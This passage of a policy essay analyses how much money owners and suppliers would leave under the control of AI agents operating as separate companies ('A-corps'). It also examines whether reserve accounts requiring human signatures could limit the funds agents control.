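The firm has little incentive to withdraw money from the fund to avoid liability if the agent earns good returns. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a claim that takes the whole fund. Leaving another $100,000 with the agent then costs the firm $1,000 a year in expected losses. If the agent earns 30% and the firm could earn 10% elsewhere, it also earns the firm an extra $20,000 a year. The firm would withdraw the money only if the annual risk of losing the fund were above about 20%, or if the agent's advantage over other investments were very small.

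The distribution company would withdraw more. Its agent needs enough money to pay suppliers, and anything above that earns nothing in the agent's account, so the company would take it out even if it faced no liability.

Withdrawn profits don't necessarily return to human control. Like the owner who split $20 million among 100 companies, the trading firm could put the profits into new companies, each with its own agent, and AI systems would control as much money as before. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each A-corp to discourage this, but a modest fee wouldn't deter a firm with millions to protect.

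Counterparties push in the other direction. Arbel and colleagues predict that in important transactions they may refuse to deal with A-corps that seem unable to cover potential damages. If the trading firm's agent wanted five $90,000 contracts at once, its suppliers might insist that its company hold $450,000. To keep the money there, they might also forbid the company to pay dividends until it had paid them. These terms would protect the suppliers by leaving the agent with more wealth for longer.

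But suppliers care about being paid, and they don't need the agent to control the money. The trading firm could guarantee the five contracts and leave only $20,000 in the agent's company. The firm would then be as liable for the contracts as if it had signed them itself, but its liability for the wholesaler's records would still be limited to $20,000. Pressure for a large fund is therefore strongest when the owner is unknown, has little money or refuses to give guarantees. Accident victims add no pressure, so the fund will usually match the size of the agent's contracts, even if the agent could cause far more damage.

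If an agent trades profitably and rarely harms anyone, its fund will probably grow, because the owner has little to gain by withdrawing the money and larger contracts may require a larger fund. Owners will keep funds small mainly for agents that are dangerous or have no use for extra cash.

Lawmakers who allowed separate funds could reduce the conflict by requiring a deposit that the agent can't spend. The trading firm could put $450,000 in a reserve account that requires a human signature for withdrawals and give the agent $20,000. The suppliers would have their security, and the agent would control less than a twentieth of the total. However, the agent would have less reason to protect money it could never use, so some of the control over it that Arbel and colleagues describe would be lost.
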